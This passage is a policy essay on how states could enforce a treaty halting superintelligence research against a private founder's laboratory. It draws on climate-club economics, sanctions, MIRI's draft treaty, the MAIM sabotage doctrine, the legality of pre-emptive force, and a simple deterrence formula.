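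Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties. They call an agreement stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) found that without penalties for outsiders, stable agreements among identical countries have only two or three members.

In a simple example with ten identical countries, each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting x units costs a country x²/2. If each acts alone, each cuts one unit and has a net gain of 9.5. If all ten act for their joint benefit, each cuts ten units and gains 100 at a cost of 50, for a net gain of 50. A country that then leaves goes back to cutting one unit, while the other nine cut nine each. It gains 82 at a cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 81.5. Members continue to gain by leaving until only three remain. A penalty on outsiders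 worth more than 31.5 would keep all ten in. Nordhaus calculates that a fairly low tariff on outsiders' exports could hold a moderate climate treaty together in this way.

Pollution cuts in nine countries still help if a tenth keeps polluting, but a halt on dangerous AI in nine countries may achieve nothing if a laboratory in the tenth builds superintelligence. A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone might stay out of a treaty to save money, but it would not host our founder's project.

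Governments that think the danger is real but survivable are more likely to host a project. In Nordhaus's model, a country acting alone counts only its own share of the damage. Suppose a project is expected to do $100 billion in damage worldwide, perhaps through cyberattacks, shared among countries in proportion to their output. A state with 0.5% of world output would expect to lose $500 million, so it would gain by hosting our founder if she brought $600 million in fees and investment. Small states therefore have the strongest reason to host her, but they are also where member states could most easily outbid her.

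The leading AI state has a different reason to hesitate, because joining means giving up a race it may be winning. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), its incentive to sign may depend heavily on the size of its lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might do better by joining. In a simple version of the argument, the leader values a shared agreement at 1 and both losing and catastrophe at 0, and the winner faces a 20% risk of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) times the value of a safe victory, so the leader should join unless it values a safe victory at more than about 1.6 times the agreement. Many politicians might value it that highly, and the paper suggests that the states behind could offer concessions to make up the difference.

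### Penalties that states would really impose

Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club: members share something valuable, each gains from belonging, they can exclude or punish outsiders cheaply, and none wants to leave. AI chips meet the third condition unusually well because so few companies make them. While chips are scarce, a supplier that refuses one customer loses little, because it can sell to another. But a treaty that halted frontier training would probably reduce demand for chips, and each refused sale would then cost the supplier more.

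That cost matters because outsiders can ignore a threat that members would not carry out. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He describes one threat that worked. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. A threat to stop buying a Gulf state's oil would be much less believable than a threat to stop selling it chips.

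Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause, which makes it take effect only once enough states have joined. In his model, every state joins and none has to restrict trade. For an AI treaty, the clause should require the states that supply chips to join, not just a set number of states, because fifty members without Taiwan could not deny anyone chips.

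Sanctions on outsiders can also go wrong. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled an embargo when countries differ in fuel demand and in how much environmental damage they suffer. Depending on those differences, the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. The countries in an AI treaty would differ even more. Many states have almost no AI compute, so a chip embargo that would alarm the Emirates would matter little to a country that had never planned a data centre.

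Barrett prefers to split a problem into several linked agreements, each with the enforcement that suits it. For AI, chip suppliers could sign a strict export agreement even if negotiations over research bans stalled. Our founder would then struggle to buy hardware in a country that had rejected the rest of the treaty.

### Sanctions, sabotage and seizure in MIRI's draft

If a host still refuses to act, Article XII of MIRI's draft lets parties take "Protective Actions" against any state or other actor that is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to try. The article applies in non-party states, so it would cover our founder's laboratory. Except in an emergency, parties must first try trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

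Sanctions have a mixed record. Scher and colleagues cite Iran, which accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions, and North Korea, which kept building weapons despite them. Both cases took years, whereas our founder's training run needs about a year. Sanctions on her host would therefore be most useful if imposed before she had her chips, or if the host expected them from the day it let her in.

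Member states could also use cyber operations. Scher and colleagues point to Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges by 2010. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the worm probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers also regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can easily resume from the last good one. A cyberattack would probably delay our founder by weeks or months unless it destroyed the chips.

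As a last resort, member states could seize the chips, disable the site or bomb it. Since our founder could not easily replace her chips under an embargo, one successful raid might end her project. The raid would have to come before training finished, because a copy of the model could be in another country within an hour.

The draft also requires the acting state to have credible evidence, keep the action proportionate, and publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the host's government. Other parties agree not to treat a measured action as aggression, but a host outside the treaty has made no such promise and may retaliate.

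A member that became a haven would face the same measures. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it complied, our founder would be moving to a country without the hardware she needed, and if it refused, the remaining parties would have a year's warning.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

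MIRI's draft adds the threat of force to a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this threat already exists without a treaty. They expect no great power to let a rival build superintelligence alone, since the rival might dominate everyone or lose control of the superintelligence. Great powers would sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, and expecting this should deter them from starting any. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally wider hostilities.

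Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence relied on features that AI lacks. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a state may not know which step should trigger an attack or be able to see that step at all. An attack could also start a war. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

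MIRI also argues that states would need inspections to know when a rival had gone too far, but MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to win those inspections. MIRI doubts that sabotage does more than slow a project down. In war games where American and Chinese players attacked each other's AI programmes, both programmes usually continued more slowly. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can see.

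Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does draw a line at a large fleet of AIs developing the next generation of AI without human researchers. Most projections say this process would take months or years to reach superintelligence, so rivals would have time to react. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits, and that sabotage does not depend on retaliation because a state attacks the project before it becomes dangerous. They concede that a determined state might still race, but it would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down.

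The replies answer the complaint about vague limits better than the complaint about weak sabotage. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* later gave rough estimates of a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then attack effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI by at least six months.

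These threats are aimed at governments with a great deal to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect them to restrain terrorists and other "rogue actors", who are less predictable. They propose instead to limit what those actors can do by controlling chips, model weights and access to dangerous abilities. A billionaire founder falls somewhere between a government and a terrorist group, since she has a fortune and a reputation to protect but no population.

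### When the target is a private laboratory

Member states could freeze the founder's assets and issue a warrant for her arrest. She couldn't pass these penalties on to anyone else, whereas economic sanctions on a country spread the harm over millions of people who had no part in the decision.

A penalty changes the founder's behaviour only if she can escape it by stopping. If she expects to lose everything either way, she might as well finish the training run. Britain imposed sanctions on the Russian banker Oleg Tinkov in March 2022. He condemned the invasion of Ukraine and gave up his Russian citizenship, and Britain lifted the sanctions in July 2023. A treaty could offer the founder similar relief if she surrendered her chips and model weights before a fixed date.

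Governments also have to treat the people on such lists fairly. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism list, because the EU had not shown him the evidence or given him a chance to answer it. The court left the freeze in place for three months to let officials correct this. A billionaire could afford excellent lawyers, so treaty parties would need a fair procedure ready before they froze anyone's assets.

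The host state is harder to pressure when the project is private, because the state can deny knowing about it, as Pakistan did with A. Q. Khan. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A host can therefore claim that it didn't know and so did not breach this duty. The parties could remove that excuse by formally giving the host their evidence, including the site's location, and setting a deadline. But this might expose a source, and an official friendly to the founder could warn them.

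A private laboratory has no army, so attacking it carries less risk of direct retaliation than attacking a government programme, though the host state and its allies might still retaliate. If the founder rents a tenth of a commercial data centre, bombing it would also destroy nine times as much hardware belonging to other customers, which might include hospitals and banks. Pressing the data centre's owner to disconnect her would be far less harmful, and an owner who needs more chips from a party state has good reason to agree.

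### Is force lawful if the host will not act?

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another without the Security Council's authorisation, except in self-defence. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". MIRI's draft relies on this article and adds that self-defence against superintelligence may have to be pre-emptive. Many lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might develop later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop a future nuclear weapon, the Security Council condemned the strike unanimously.

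Some governments claim a right to act inside a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop a private group from attacking others. The United States made this claim in September 2014, when it told the UN why it was striking Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent. Britain, Australia, Canada and Turkey have used similar arguments. Russia and Syria rejected the American claim, and Mexico and Brazil have questioned the doctrine at the UN. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice left open whether states have a right of self-defence against large attacks by private armed groups.

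Even if the doctrine is good law, it only removes the objection that the host did not carry out the attack. There must still be an attack, and our founder's training of a model may not count as one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state's bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, but that argument is hard to extend to a company whose host says it is doing ordinary research. The parties cannot settle the matter in their own treaty either, because a treaty does not bind outsiders and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over other agreements.

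A government too weak to search a guarded site might invite foreign police to help, and its consent would make the raid lawful. The disputed doctrine matters mostly when the host refuses, and hosts that refuse are also the most likely to fight back. The only uncontroversial legal basis for a raid without the host's consent is a Security Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* accepts the use of force against a determined holdout, and even war if the holdout escalates. It argues that saving humanity justifies limited military action if anything does. Governments that accepted this moral argument might act whether or not the law allowed it. That would set a precedent that other states could use to justify force for much weaker reasons.

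### Which penalties would make the founder hold back

A simple condition describes the founder's choice. Let d be the chance that someone stops her, V the value she places on success, L the penalty if she is caught and C the cost of the project. She holds back if

(1 − d)V < dL + C

or, rearranged, if V is less than (dL + C) ÷ (1 − d). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same formula for a state considering a nuclear first strike, where L is the damage from the enemy's reply.

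Suppose the project costs $1 billion. The table gives the most that success could be worth to her before she would go ahead.

| Chance that someone stops her | Penalty of $5 billion | Penalty of $10 billion | Penalty of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.5 billion | $3.8 billion | $14 billion |
| 50% | $7 billion | $12 billion | $52 billion |
| 90% | $55 billion | $100 billion | $460 billion |
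| 99% | $595 billion | $1,090 billion | $5,050 billion |

Doubling the penalty doesn't quite double the threshold, while raising the chance of stopping her from 90% to 99% multiplies it about elevenfold. Parties with limited money should therefore usually prioritize finding and stopping projects over making sentences harsher. Penalties are also limited by what a founder has left to lose. A founder with $6.5 billion who has spent $1 billion on the project has about $5 billion left to lose, along with her freedom.

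A $5 billion penalty would deter a founder who hopes to own a company worth $2 trillion, roughly the value indicated in Anthropic's prospectus, only if the chance of stopping her were above 99.7%. Some people value success far more than that. A founder who believes that superintelligence will end disease and ageing may value success so highly that no fine or prison sentence would deter her. She may also fear that someone worse will build it if she does not. A treaty that visibly stopped everyone else would weaken that fear, but not her hopes for medicine.

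The parties can deter such a person only by denying her the means to build the AI. Let q be the chance that the project works if nobody stops it. The left side of the condition then becomes q(1 − d)V. With a $5 billion penalty and a 50% chance of being stopped, she goes ahead only if success is worth more than $7 billion to her, assuming the project is certain to work unless stopped. If a shortage of chips and staff cuts q to 1%, that threshold rises to $700 billion. How much she wants to succeed no longer matters if she can't get enough chips at any price, which makes q zero, or if C is more than she can raise.

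The condition assumes that she knows these numbers and weighs them calmly. Her decision depends on her own estimate of d, and people who build companies tend to be optimistic about their chances. This is another reason to rely on controlling chips, which works even against someone who misjudges the risk.

### The costs of enforcement

Governments that act on secret evidence will sometimes be wrong. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles because a soil sample appeared to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. It also froze the American accounts of the owner, Salah Idris. He sued, and in May 1999 the government released his money without proving its case. If agencies are 90% sure of each target, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attacks will hit an innocent site. A data centre's purpose is harder to see than a factory's,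 so 90% may be optimistic.

Attacks can also make a programme more dangerous. Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraq's nuclear records, has argued that the Osirak strike pushed Saddam Hussein from a hesitant programme into a larger, secret one. A private founder couldn't draw on a state's resources as he did, but after an attack, a host government that had merely tolerated her might decide it needed its own AI programme. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The parties can do this at home but cannot make a non-party do it.

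The surveillance needed to catch a hidden laboratory could continue after the danger has passed. Officials who can track chips, payments and researchers' jobs could use the same records against journalists or political opponents. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft treaty creates some of this risk, but argue that having no treaty would be worse because one to ten people might then control superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence soon. They propose narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several countries, though joint control depends on who sits on the council.

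In MIRI's November 2025 draft, the Executive Council starts with only the United States and China, and it reviews Protective Actions after they happen. If one of them bombed a data centre in a small state, that state would have to appeal to a council on which its attacker held one of the two seats. The council in the earlier version has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected, and makes most decisions by simple majority. That is slower but fairer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unequal because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and India has refused to join partly for this reason. States that helped to write the rules are less likely to shelter someone who breaks them, so a larger council might improve enforcement as well as fairness.

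The powers that enforce the treaty also have the most valuable AI companies to protect. In the steel dispute, the United States broke WTO rules for about twenty-one months before it backed down, and Barrett thinks it probably did so because of the delay between offence and penalty. An American company under an AI treaty might finish a forbidden training run while its government argued about definitions. MIRI's draft shortens the delay by requiring a state to answer a complaint within five days. But a ruling against an American company would be difficult if the United States could block it.

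Exceptions are another weakness. The earlier version lets two-thirds of the council approve runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Governments would lobby for their own companies, and a general-purpose model could start as a medical project. If the founder's home state won such an exception for her old competitors, other countries would struggle to believe that it wanted her laboratory closed for safety reasons.
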